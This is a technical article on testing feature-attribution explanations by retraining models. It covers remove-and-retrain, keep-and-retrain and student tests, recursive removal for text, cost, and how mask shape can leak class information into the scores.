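# Testing explanations by retraining: remove-and-retrain, student tests and the leaks that distort them

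## Why explanations are tested by training a second model

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of several classes. Its developers supply labelled examples instead of writing the rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Nobody can work out the resulting rule by reading those numbers, so researchers have built methods to explain a model's outputs. A widely used kind of explanation identifies the parts of the input that mattered for a particular output. One way to check such an explanation is to alter the inputs according to it, train a second model on the altered inputs, and measure how well it performs.

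### From importance map to mask

Features are the units that an explanation ranks, such as pixels or patches in an image, words in a text, or columns in a table. An explainer is a method that takes a trained model (the explained model) and an input, and gives every feature a score. The full set of scores is an importance map.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the now-standard image example. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They then applied their explainer, LIME. It greys out random patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted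 sum to the results. For a husky misclassified as a wolf, the patches with high weights were the snow.

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The film is slow-moving and poorly acted" negative, and an explainer scores its seven words 0, 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0.6 and 0.7. Most tests convert such scores into a mask, which marks the highest-scoring features with 1 and the rest with 0. The number of features marked 1 is fixed by a budget. With a budget of three words, the mask here is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Because the mask doesn't record how far apart the scores were, testers usually repeat a test at several budgets.

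Different explainers produce quite different masks for the same model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran seven explainers on a sentiment classifier and compared the top 10% of words that each one picked. Two random picks would overlap by 0.10. The closest pair of explainers overlapped by 0.49, and every other pair by between 0.11 and 0.30. Some of this disagreement arises because the explainers answer different questions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the blank or average input with which a method compares the real one. A user who wants to know which words the classifier relied on still needs a reason to choose one explainer over another.

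### Faithfulness, and the lack of an answer key

Such a user wants faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The snow map is faithful but absurd as an account of what makes an animal a wolf. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction.

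People cannot tell whether an explanation is correct by looking at it. When a map looks odd, either the explainer has failed or the model has learned something odd, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a viewer has no way to tell which. Having people mark the "right" words in advance and scoring the overlap doesn't help either, because those marks record what a model ought to use rather than what it actually uses. Even an improvement in users' performance is weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors even though all of its explanations would be false.

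There is no ground truth to check an explanation against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the paradox of explanation evaluation. Inventing a data set whose labels follow a known rule is not enough, because a model can score 100% on it without having learned that rule. *AttributionLab* (2023) therefore argues for designing the network by hand as well, but concedes that results on hand-designed networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

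All other ways of evaluating explanations are indirect, and there are many. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted 362 publications on the subject into 41 groups of metrics. For language models, the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

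### The deletion test

The oldest of the common proxies rests on the idea that destroying the pixels an importance map ranks highest should lower the model's score the most. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned this into a procedure in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours one at a time, from most to least important. After each replacement, they measured how far the same classifier's score for the original class had fallen. They did this for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and averaged the fall over all steps and over 5,040 images per data set. A larger average fall means a better explainer, and a random order of squares serves as the baseline.

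The versions for text are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when you remove the top-ranked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when you keep only those words, so lower is better. All these measures take little compute because they require no training.

Deletion tests are weak because they alter the input. A photograph with some squares replaced by coloured noise is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. This difference between training and test inputs is called distribution shift, and it often makes models fail for reasons unrelated to the task. A fall in the score can therefore mean that the deleted squares contained the evidence, or only that the picture no longer resembles the training data.

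Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be by deleting pixels at random, so that no explainer was involved. Their ResNet-50 network correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Lost information can therefore account for at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the remaining 63 came from unfamiliarity.

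The same thing happens with text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several ways of withholding words from an instruction-tuned Gemma language model: erasing them, replacing them with a neutral token, and blocking the model's attention to them. A detector often classed the results of each method as outside the model's training distribution.

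Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual form of this criticism. They argue that for one fixed model the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because somebody replaced the features and the output changed. They still think the deletion test is flawed, but for a different reason. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and the tester "removes" a word by substituting a special MASK token. Every deletion then gives the same input, a lone MASK, which never appeared in training, so the model's answer depends on accidents such as the random numbers with which training began. Each word's score partly measures those accidents, but the person reading it takes it to show what the model learned. This version of the complaint seems sounder, because it holds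 even for someone who cares about only one particular model.

### What retraining changes

To test an explainer by retraining, the tester runs it on every training and test input, turns each resulting map into a mask, and applies the mask to the input. The tester then trains a new model, the evaluator model, from random initial weights on the altered training set. Its accuracy on the altered test set is the explainer's score. Because the evaluator model saw blanked-out regions throughout training, their unfamiliarity no longer lowers its accuracy. If it still can't identify the class, the masks have probably removed the evidence for it.

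The drawback, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the evaluator is a different model from the one being explained. It has the same architecture but different weights, and it can use evidence that the explained model never used. It also learns from the holes left by deletion, so it may even infer the class from their shape. Hase and colleagues propose avoiding a second model by showing the explained model randomly masked copies of its inputs during training, so that the deletion test can then be run on it directly. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text data sets. The method is attractive for a team that is about to train a model, but it doesn't help anyone who must explain a model that somebody else has already trained.

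### Why accuracy stands in for information

Retraining tests are meant to measure how much evidence about the class remains in an altered input. Information theory calls this quantity mutual information, the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about a result C. In symbols, I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X), where the entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about C, and H(C|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning X. For example, the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a witness who always reports it correctly supplies one bit, while one who makes up the answer supplies none.

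In a task with two equally common classes, the class corresponds to the coin and the altered image to the witness's report. Photographs vary in too many ways for anyone to compute the mutual information directly, but it sets lower and upper limits on the best possible guesser's accuracy. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives these limits for the two-class case. If the altered image carries I bits of information about the class, the best possible guesser is right at least (I + 1)/2 of the time. The upper limit is the success rate at which a guesser would still have 1 − I bits of uncertainty about the class.

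With half a bit of information, the limits on accuracy are 75% and about 89%, and both can occur when a listener guesses tosses of a fair coin from a witness's reports. A witness who reports every toss and is right 89% of the time, with no sign of which reports are wrong, gives half a bit of information per toss. So does a witness who reports half the tosses perfectly and admits to missing the rest, but the listener has to guess the missing tosses and is right only 75% of the time overall. If the second witness sees 60% of the tosses instead, the listener gets 0.6 bits and is right 80% of the time, which is more information than the first witness gives but lower accuracy. Rong and colleagues write that higher mutual information "almost always" brings higher accuracy. That is reliable enough to tell a strong explainer from a useless one, but the exceptions are a reason for caution when two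 explainers' scores are only a few points apart.

These limits also assume a perfect guesser, which a trained network is not. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but a reader without the key can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a narrower quantity, the information that a reader of limited ability can extract, which equals mutual information only when the reader's ability is unlimited. An evaluator model's accuracy reflects this narrower quantity and depends on the model's design and how long it trained, so scores are comparable only when every explainer gets the same kind of evaluator model and the same training.

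### Explaining the data or explaining the model

It also matters whether the information is about the true label or the model's output. The features that predict the label reflect the data, and they can differ from the features that predict the output, which reflect the model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the difference with a model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They explained it with two variants of Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing credit. The variant that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, while the variant that preserves them gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues regard both answers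 as legitimate for different people. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model used, and in the paper's loan data the first variant was much better at finding changes that lowered the predicted risk. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model, and in a simulated response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, the second variant found more of the 40.

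An evaluator model trained on true labels measures how well the data predict those labels, even through inputs that the explained model ignores. Suppose a faithful explainer ranks waist circumference first for a mortality model that doesn't use body mass index. The tester deletes the waist column and retrains on a table that includes body mass index. The new model can recover much of the lost evidence from body mass index, so accuracy may hardly change and the faithful explanation scores poorly. Cai and colleagues call this remaining evidence residual information. Hooker and colleagues advise testers to blank out any inputs that the explained model is known to ignore before retraining. That would solve the problem here, but nobody has a list of such inputs for a deep network.

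Testers can make the measurement reflect the explained model more closely by training the evaluator model to predict that model's outputs instead of the true labels. This matters most where the explained model is wrong, as with the husky in the snow. It does not solve the waist problem, because body mass index also helps predict the mortality model's outputs.

### Three kinds of test

Retraining tests differ in what the second model receives and in what counts as success.

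| Test | The second model trains on | Sign of a good explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Inputs without their top-ranked features | Accuracy falls steeply |
| Keep and retrain | Only the top-ranked features | Accuracy stays high |
| Teach a student | Whole inputs and the explained model's outputs, with explanations as an extra aid | The student matches the explained model more often than one taught without explanations |

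Hooker and colleagues introduced the first two together. Using the first, they found that several popular explainers did no better than random deletion. Pruthi and colleagues proposed a version of the third in which the student has no explanations at test time, because an explanation could reveal the answer.

When the evidence in an input is redundant, an explainer must find all of it to score well on removal, but can score well on keeping by finding just enough of it. In the review sentence, an explainer that picks only "slow-moving" does well when the tester keeps its choice, because that word is enough to show that the review is negative. It does badly when the tester removes its choice, because "poorly acted" is still there.

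All three tests grade an explainer over a whole data set. Accuracy is calculated over many cases, and the evaluator model is trained using thousands of masks, so the result cannot be divided into scores for individual explanations. Rong and colleagues distinguish local fidelity, measured on one sample, from global fidelity, measured on the whole data set, and retraining measures global fidelity. Hase and colleagues criticize ROAR for this, since the deletion test, despite its faults, can score a single image or sentence. An explainer that is right about most loan applications but badly wrong about a small group of them can still score higher than its rivals, and a rejected applicant cannot learn from that score which group they are in.

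## How to run a remove-and-retrain test

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, for image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied it to text, graphs and time series. Developers of new explainers still use it to compare their methods with older ones. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reports a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Removing the half of the pixels that the new explainer ranked highest reduced accuracy to about 30%, a larger drop than any rival explainer produced. The meaning of such a number depends on several choices that the tester makes.

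### The procedure

The steps in full are:

1. Run the explainer on every training input and every test input, and rank the features of each input by importance.
2. Pick a removal level t. In every input, replace the top t per cent of features with an uninformative fill value. Hooker and colleagues used the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new model of the same architecture on the altered training set, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
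4. Repeat the training several times (five in the original study) and average the results.
5. Do the same at other removal levels and for a random ranking, and plot accuracy against t.

A good explainer's curve falls early and stays well below the random one. The tester computes the rankings from the original model and does not recompute them as t rises.

The fill value matters because explainers often use one themselves. Integrated gradients, for example, measures importance relative to a reference image that stands for "nothing there". Cai and colleagues argue that the tester should fill the holes with the same reference, since the scores only make sense in relation to it. The original study instead used a black reference image for integrated gradients and filled the holes with the average colour. Using the average is simple and treats all explainers alike. But any constant colour leaves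 a visible hole, so some testers prefer fill values that blend in and hide the mask. In text, replacing a word with a special mask token is better than deleting it, because deletion shortens the text, and length may be a clue to the class.

Hooker and colleagues used removal levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Testing a single level takes less compute but can miss a drop that occurs at a higher one. A 100% level is also worth adding because it shows how well the evaluator model does once all the removable input is gone. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, for a task about the logical relation between two sentences. With one sentence of each pair completely masked, the language model RoBERTa still scored 71%, against 34% for always guessing the most common class, because the other sentence contained so much information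 about the answer. It is hard to tell explainers apart when accuracy can't fall below 71%.

Five runs were plenty for the large image collections. The highest variance Hooker and colleagues saw between runs on ImageNet was 1.32%. Smaller tasks can be much noisier. On one synthetic reading task, RoBERTa averaged 81% on unaltered text over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 88%. The repeats cover only part of the uncertainty, because Hooker and colleagues took all the rankings for a data set from one stored model. Their five runs show how much the results varied with retraining, but not whether the explainer would have done as well on a retrained copy of the explained model.

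### Which labels to train on

The usual training targets are the true labels, as in the ROAR pseudo-code in Song, Cha and Seo (2026), *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They make the curve easy to compare with the model's ordinary accuracy. But in that pseudo-code the explainer explains the class that the model *predicted*, which is a problem whenever the prediction is wrong. For the husky that the classifier called a wolf, a faithful explainer ranks the snow first. Deleting the snow may well make the husky easier to recognize, which would raise accuracy and give the faithful explanation a worse score.

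Madsen and colleagues avoid this by having the explainer explain the true class, whatever the model predicted, so that the faithfulness score doesn't depend on how often the model is right. But the tester then uses the true label to decide what to delete, so the deletions can reveal the label. Suppose the explainer removes "bad" from negative reviews, where it supports the label, and leaves it in positive ones. Any remaining "bad" is then a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose as they masked more words, which should be impossible if masking only destroys information. They also point out that people who use explanations in practice don't have the true labels.

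The alternative is to explain the predicted class and train the evaluator model on the predictions too. The husky's target is then "wolf", and deleting the snow correctly counts in the explainer's favour. This seems the better choice for learning about one particular model. However, if that model fits its training data almost perfectly, its outputs there are nearly the same as the true labels, so the evaluator model is trained on hardly any of the errors it is supposed to learn. Predictions on data that the explained model never trained on would contain more of these errors.

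### An artificial data set with a known answer

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues made a data set with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the class. Each example follows the formula

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise.

Here x is the list of 16 feature values and y is the class. The number z is the signal, and its sign decides the class. Only the first four of the 16 entries in the list a are nonzero, so z affects only four features. The number η is a disturbance that affects all 16 features through the list d and is roughly ten times as strong as the signal. ε adds a little separate noise to each feature. The lists a and d stay fixed, while z, η and ε are new for every example.

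The explained model was a weighted sum fitted by least squares. Hooker and colleagues compared the correct ranking, a random ranking and the worst possible one, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Under the worst ranking, the retrained model's accuracy did not fall until they had removed 12 of the 16 features (75%), which correctly showed that the ranking was useless as an explanation. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked fairly good.

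This follows from the formula, in which each informative feature is mostly η with a faint trace of z. The model can recover z only by cancelling η, and the other 12 features help because they are almost entirely η. If the tester blanks out some of those 12 and keeps the old weights, η no longer cancels and it swamps the signal, even though the signal is still there. Retraining finds new weights that cancel η using the remaining features.

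The fitted model therefore does use the 12 "uninformative" features. It generally gives them nonzero weights, so a completely faithful explanation would give them some credit. The answer key for this data set lists the features that contain the class signal, and ROAR recovered those features. The experiment is good evidence that ROAR can locate information in data, but weaker evidence that it measures faithfulness to a model.

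### The 2019 image study

The main study used three sets of training photographs: 1.28 million of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, about 47,000 of birds from Birdsnap, and about 76,000 of dishes from Food-101. Both the explained model and the evaluator model were ResNet-50 networks.

Hooker and colleagues built their explainers from three basic methods. Plain gradients measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up such measurements at 25 points on the way from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation is a gradient variant that blocks negative signals as they travel back through the network. They then combined each method with three ways of pooling 15 maps made from noisy copies of the same image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, squared SmoothGrad squares every score before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance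 of the scores. They counted 18 methods in all and tested them at five levels, both keeping and removing the top pixels. They made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

Two control rankings did not depend on the model. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that traces the outlines in a picture by marking where brightness changes sharply. An explainer that does no better than the random ranking hasn't found the important pixels, at least as ROAR measures them. The Sobel filter is a tougher comparison because its maps can look like sensible explanations even though they use no information from the classifier.

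Hooker and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent, after removing the top 90% of pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
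| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Squared SmoothGrad (gradients) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than random deletion and the edge filter. The paper describes them as worse than random at every removal level, though its results include small exceptions. At 10% removal on Birdsnap, for example, guided backpropagation lowered accuracy to 58.47%, compared with 60.11% for random deletion. Without retraining, both the three methods and random deletion had appeared to work.

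Ordinary SmoothGrad needs 15 times as much computation as a single map and often did worse. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of plain gradients left the evaluator model with 65.02% accuracy, less than two points below its accuracy on whole photographs. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad beat both controls by a wide margin.

The basic methods did consistently worse than the random ranking, whereas an explainer that produced pure noise would tie with it. To do worse, a method has to leave more evidence in the picture than chance would, so its rankings must be related to the image's content in some way. The results therefore can't simply mean that gradients are uninformative. Cai and colleagues got the same worse-than-random result for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients with three other network designs on smaller image collections,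 so the result isn't specific to one network.

Hooker and colleagues did not know why the two best-scoring methods did so well. Squaring the scores of a single map, which moves strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking, did only slightly better than random. They noticed that the two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. This difference is a reason not to read the table as a ranking by faithfulness, because Song and colleagues have since shown that blurring an importance map usually improves its score.

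### The evaluator is a different model

Hooker and colleagues answer the objection that the evaluator is a different model from the original by considering each possible outcome. If accuracy drops after removal, they argue, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, so the explainer did well. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed inputs may have been useless to the original model, in which case the explainer's bad score is correct. Useless inputs include those whose information the model couldn't use, such as an input with a curved relationship to the output when the model can only fit straight lines. Or the removed inputs may have mattered, but other inputs contain the same information. In that case, they say, accuracy will drop sharply once more inputs are removed, which will reveal the duplication.

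This reasoning fails in cases like that of the waist measurement, and a smaller example shows how badly. Suppose a model decides whether a patient has a fever from a table with four columns: oral temperature, ear temperature, shoe size and month of birth. Half of the patients have a fever, and either thermometer is enough to tell. The model relies on oral temperature, has picked up tiny accidental weights on shoe size and month of birth, and ignores ear temperature. A faithful ranking is therefore oral, shoe, month, ear. An unfaithful explainer puts ear temperature first and oral temperature second. With an ideal evaluator model, the accuracies are:

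| Ranking | 1 column removed | 2 removed | 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random for each patient | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| Unfaithful | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The faithful explainer gets the worst score because the evaluator model switches to the ear thermometer. Random deletion scores better because it sometimes removes both thermometers, which happens for one patient in six when it deletes two columns. The unfaithful explainer gets the best score, although the column it ranks first is one that the model never used.

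So a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the original model used everything the tester removed. The late drop doesn't confirm the ranking either. The faithful ranking's curve falls when the tester removes the fourth column, and the tester can infer that ear temperature was informative. But a ranking of shoe, month, oral, ear would produce exactly the same curve, even though it is wrong about the most important column.

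Hooker and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that ROAR is unsuitable for very simple decision rules that ignore some of their inputs, and that for these a random ranking can beat the best possible explainer. They consider deep networks safe because every input can contribute to the output. However, an input may still contribute far less than the evidence in it justifies. Cai and colleagues note that standard learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model uses all the relevant features in proportion to their real importance. Most networks probably underuse some relevant features to some degree, and the fever model is an extreme case.

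Others describe what ROAR measures more narrowly. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduced an explainer and tested it with ROAR, describes the result as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the data set. Madsen and colleagues say they evaluate an architecture rather than a specific trained model. Both descriptions fit the fever example better than the original reply does.

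### Recursive removal for text

Duplication is a particular problem in text, where a review may contain a dozen words that can each determine its class. For simple decision rules, Hooker and colleagues suggest recomputing the importance scores after each round of retraining. They judged that this would take too much computation in their own study and was unnecessary for deep networks. Madsen and colleagues based their text version, Recursive ROAR, on this recomputation.

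They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, and run the explainer again on the new model and the masked text. They then mask another 10% according to the new scores, and repeat this until no words are left. In the sentence "The film is slow-moving and poorly acted", the first round might mask "slow-moving". The retrained model has to rely on "poorly", so a faithful explainer now ranks "poorly" first and the next round masks it. In the fever example, the second round with a faithful explainer would remove ear temperature, and accuracy would fall to 50% after two columns.

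On the artificial data set, Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a linear model as the importance scores, whereas Hooker and colleagues had used rankings fixed in advance. With the linear model's weights, ordinary ROAR gave a worse curve than the correct ranking, and the recursive version matched the correct curve exactly. On real data, the two versions differed most when the models had to detect diabetes from long hospital records. On that task, plain gradients beat random masking only in the recursive test, for both networks they tried. This counts against the claim that deep networks don't need recomputed scores.

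To compare explainers, Madsen and colleagues reduce each plot to one number. They take the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve, and divide it by the area between the random curve and a flat line at the accuracy with everything masked. A score of 100% would mean masking by the explainer's ranking removed all the evidence at once, and a negative score means the ranking did worse than random.

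They tested four explainers on eight data sets with two kinds of network, RoBERTa and an older design called an LSTM. No explainer was best in every case. On the sentence-pair task, integrated gradients scored −14% with the LSTM and 57% with RoBERTa. On the hardest of three synthetic reading tasks, it scored 26% with the LSTM and −28% with RoBERTa. So an explainer that did well in a published study may not do well on a new model or task.

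Masking 10% at a time is a compromise, since several words that duplicate each other can remain after a round. Madsen and colleagues also tried masking one token (a word or piece of a word) per round, for up to ten rounds. On the diabetes records, masking ten tokens, chosen one at a time by integrated gradients, lowered RoBERTa's score to 55%. Masking 10% in a single step, about 51 tokens, lowered it only to 65%.

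Recursion doesn't answer the objection that the test involves a different model. From the second round onwards, the explainer is explaining retrained models rather than the original, so part of its score can come from describing those models well. Someone who wants to know about a model already in use learns only how the explainer tends to perform on models of that kind.

### Regression

Some models predict a quantity instead of a class, so they have no accuracy to plot. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) adapted ROAR to two such models, one for house values in Bangalore and one for the invariant mass in electron collisions recorded at CERN. They plotted the Huber loss on held-out data, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. A good explainer should make this loss rise early. They filled removed columns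 with the training-data average for continuous features and the most common training-data value for discrete ones.

The ranking also needs to change, because a feature can matter by pushing a prediction down as well as up, and the loss counts errors in both directions. Hama and colleagues therefore expected ranking features by the absolute size of their scores to work better than ranking them by signed scores, which they ran as a control.

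Hama and colleagues tested integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. To their surprise, the curves were nearly straight lines from the error with all features to the error with none, so removing the "important" features raised the error about as much as removing the others. The signed control did almost as well as the absolute ranking. The researchers suggest that either both explainers had failed or most of the columns could be reconstructed from the rest.

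In their deletion test on the CERN data, which involves no retraining, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients scored 16.8 and 16.3, against −0.3 for a random order. The rankings clearly made a difference to the fitted model, even allowing for the unfamiliar inputs that a deletion test creates, so the retrained models probably reconstructed the missing information from other columns.

### What it costs, and when to skip the retraining

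ROAR takes a lot of computation because the tester has to explain the whole training set, whereas a deletion test needs explanations for only some test inputs, and then has to train many models. Generating the explanations can be as serious a burden as training the models. Combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, at the settings Hooker and colleagues used, takes 15 × 25 = 375 gradient computations per image, or about 500 million for ImageNet before any retraining begins.

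Rong and colleagues evaluated one explainer on the much smaller CIFAR-10 collection. ROAR took 65 minutes on one graphics card, and the same evaluation without retraining took 18 seconds. Madsen and colleagues needed 10 minutes to test plain gradients with RoBERTa on a set of film reviews, and 2 hours 10 minutes to test integrated gradients. They considered the test impractical for the Kernel SHAP family of methods and for large language models. In their 2026 review, Sarpong and Commey note that testers have mostly used ROAR at small scale because it takes so much computation, but they still rank it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness.

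Most teams can run a small version of the test. Song and colleagues used removal levels of 10, 30 and 50%, with five trials at each level and 50 passes through the data, on a single consumer graphics card. For their bird photographs, they saved time by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. This departs from the original method, and the pretrained network may recognize evidence that it could not have learned from the altered training set alone.

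Skipping the retraining is risky with ordinary image networks. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested whether large gradients mark the pixels that distinguish the classes. Without retraining, the tests on normally trained models indicated that they do in one family of networks but not in another. The paper suggests that different amounts of distribution shift may explain the disagreement.

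Vision transformers are an exception because they process an image as a set of patches, so a tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared a vision transformer with a ResNet-50 in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. The ResNet soon changed its predictions even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first, and retraining it on images with half the patches missing greatly reduced the problem. The transformer behaved much the same with or without such training. A tester can therefore run a deletion test on the transformer without retraining it, so the test takes less computation and the score describes the original model.

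For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends an idea from Hase and colleagues, who trained the model being explained on masked inputs. The paper varies the share of masked words during training from none to all, so RoBERTa can go through the whole recursive test without retraining. It also adds a statistical check for whether the masked texts are still in-distribution for the model. The explainer then only has to process the test set.

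## When the shape of the removed region gives away the class

In a remove-and-retrain test, high accuracy after removal counts against the explainer because the evidence seems to have survived. But the retrained model may be using the removed region itself as evidence. Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct explainer marks the object, and the tester blanks it out. The blank is where the object was, so the retrained model can classify every picture correctly from the position of the blank. Accuracy doesn't fall, and a correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

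Mask leakage occurs when class information reaches the evaluator model through the position or shape of the mask instead of through feature values. For example, a mask that traces a bird's outline can help the model identify the species. Such leakage may be one reason three basic explainers did worse than random deletion in the image study by Hooker and colleagues, since a random mask is unrelated to the class.

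### Splitting the score into its parts

Call the class C, the mask M and the altered image x′, and imagine an observer who sees both the mask and the altered image. If the observer looks at the mask first, it supplies I(C;M) of information about the class. The image then adds I(C;x′|M), where the bar means "for someone who already knows M". If the observer looks at the image first, it supplies I(x′;C), and the mask then adds I(C;M|x′). The total must be the same either way, so

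I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The left side is the outcome of the test. Rong and colleagues call the terms on the right the feature information, the mask information and the mitigator. They want to measure the feature information, but the mask information raises the outcome unless the mitigator cancels it.

The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask adds once the altered image is known. It vanishes when the mask can be worked out from the image alone. Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour that rarely occurs in the original pictures has this effect, because marking every pixel of that colour recovers the mask.

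In the left-or-right task, suppose that the object appears equally often on each side of a plain background, so that the class is worth one bit. Each mask covers one half of the picture. A correct explainer always picks the half with the object, and a useless one picks a half at random. The terms, in bits, are then:

| Half removed | Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best possible accuracy |
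|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's | Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Random | Grey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The object's | Matching background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Random | Matching background | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

With a grey fill, the two explainers tie. When a random mask happens to hide the object, the evaluator model can still infer the answer because the other half is empty. With a fill that matches the background, the location of the hole is hidden, and the correct explainer gets the lower accuracy, as it should.

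Despite its name, the feature information measures only what the pixels add to the information in the mask. If the tester keeps the half of the image containing the object instead of removing it, the object is visible, but the feature information is still zero because the mask alone determines the class. When a class depends on position, a correct mask necessarily reveals information about the class.

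Leakage raises accuracy in both kinds of test, so it lowers explainers' scores under removal and raises them under keep-and-retrain. Rong and colleagues describe an importance map that makes the tester cover pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. The map is worthless as an explanation, but it would get the best possible keep-and-retrain score. Explainers that learn to select features can learn to encode the class this way during training.

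### Checking for the leak

A tester can measure the mask information by training a classifier to predict the class from the masks alone, which are black-and-white images of the pixels the explainer selected. Rong and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and eight explainers: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad versions of each. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full photographs.

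A faithful explainer can score high on this check. If a model recognizes horses by their outline, a faithful mask will look like a horse. The score matters only if the evaluator model can detect the mask in the altered images, and testing that requires a second check.

For this, the tester trains another small network to label each pixel of an altered image as original or filled in. Rong and colleagues used one with three convolutional layers. When they filled the holes with the average colour, the network made almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero and nothing offset the mask information. If the fill were undetectable, the network could only guess, and it would be wrong about half the time if half the pixels were filled in.

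They conclude that the feature values "do not play an important role in the evaluation", but their own results suggest this is too strong. The two checks show only that the evaluator model could have used the mask. With SmoothGrad masks and a constant fill, accuracy after removal stayed between 65% and 76% at every level tested. When they switched to a fill that hides the mask much better, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from traces of the mask or from evidence that the new fill restored, but the pixels left in place probably contributed a good deal.

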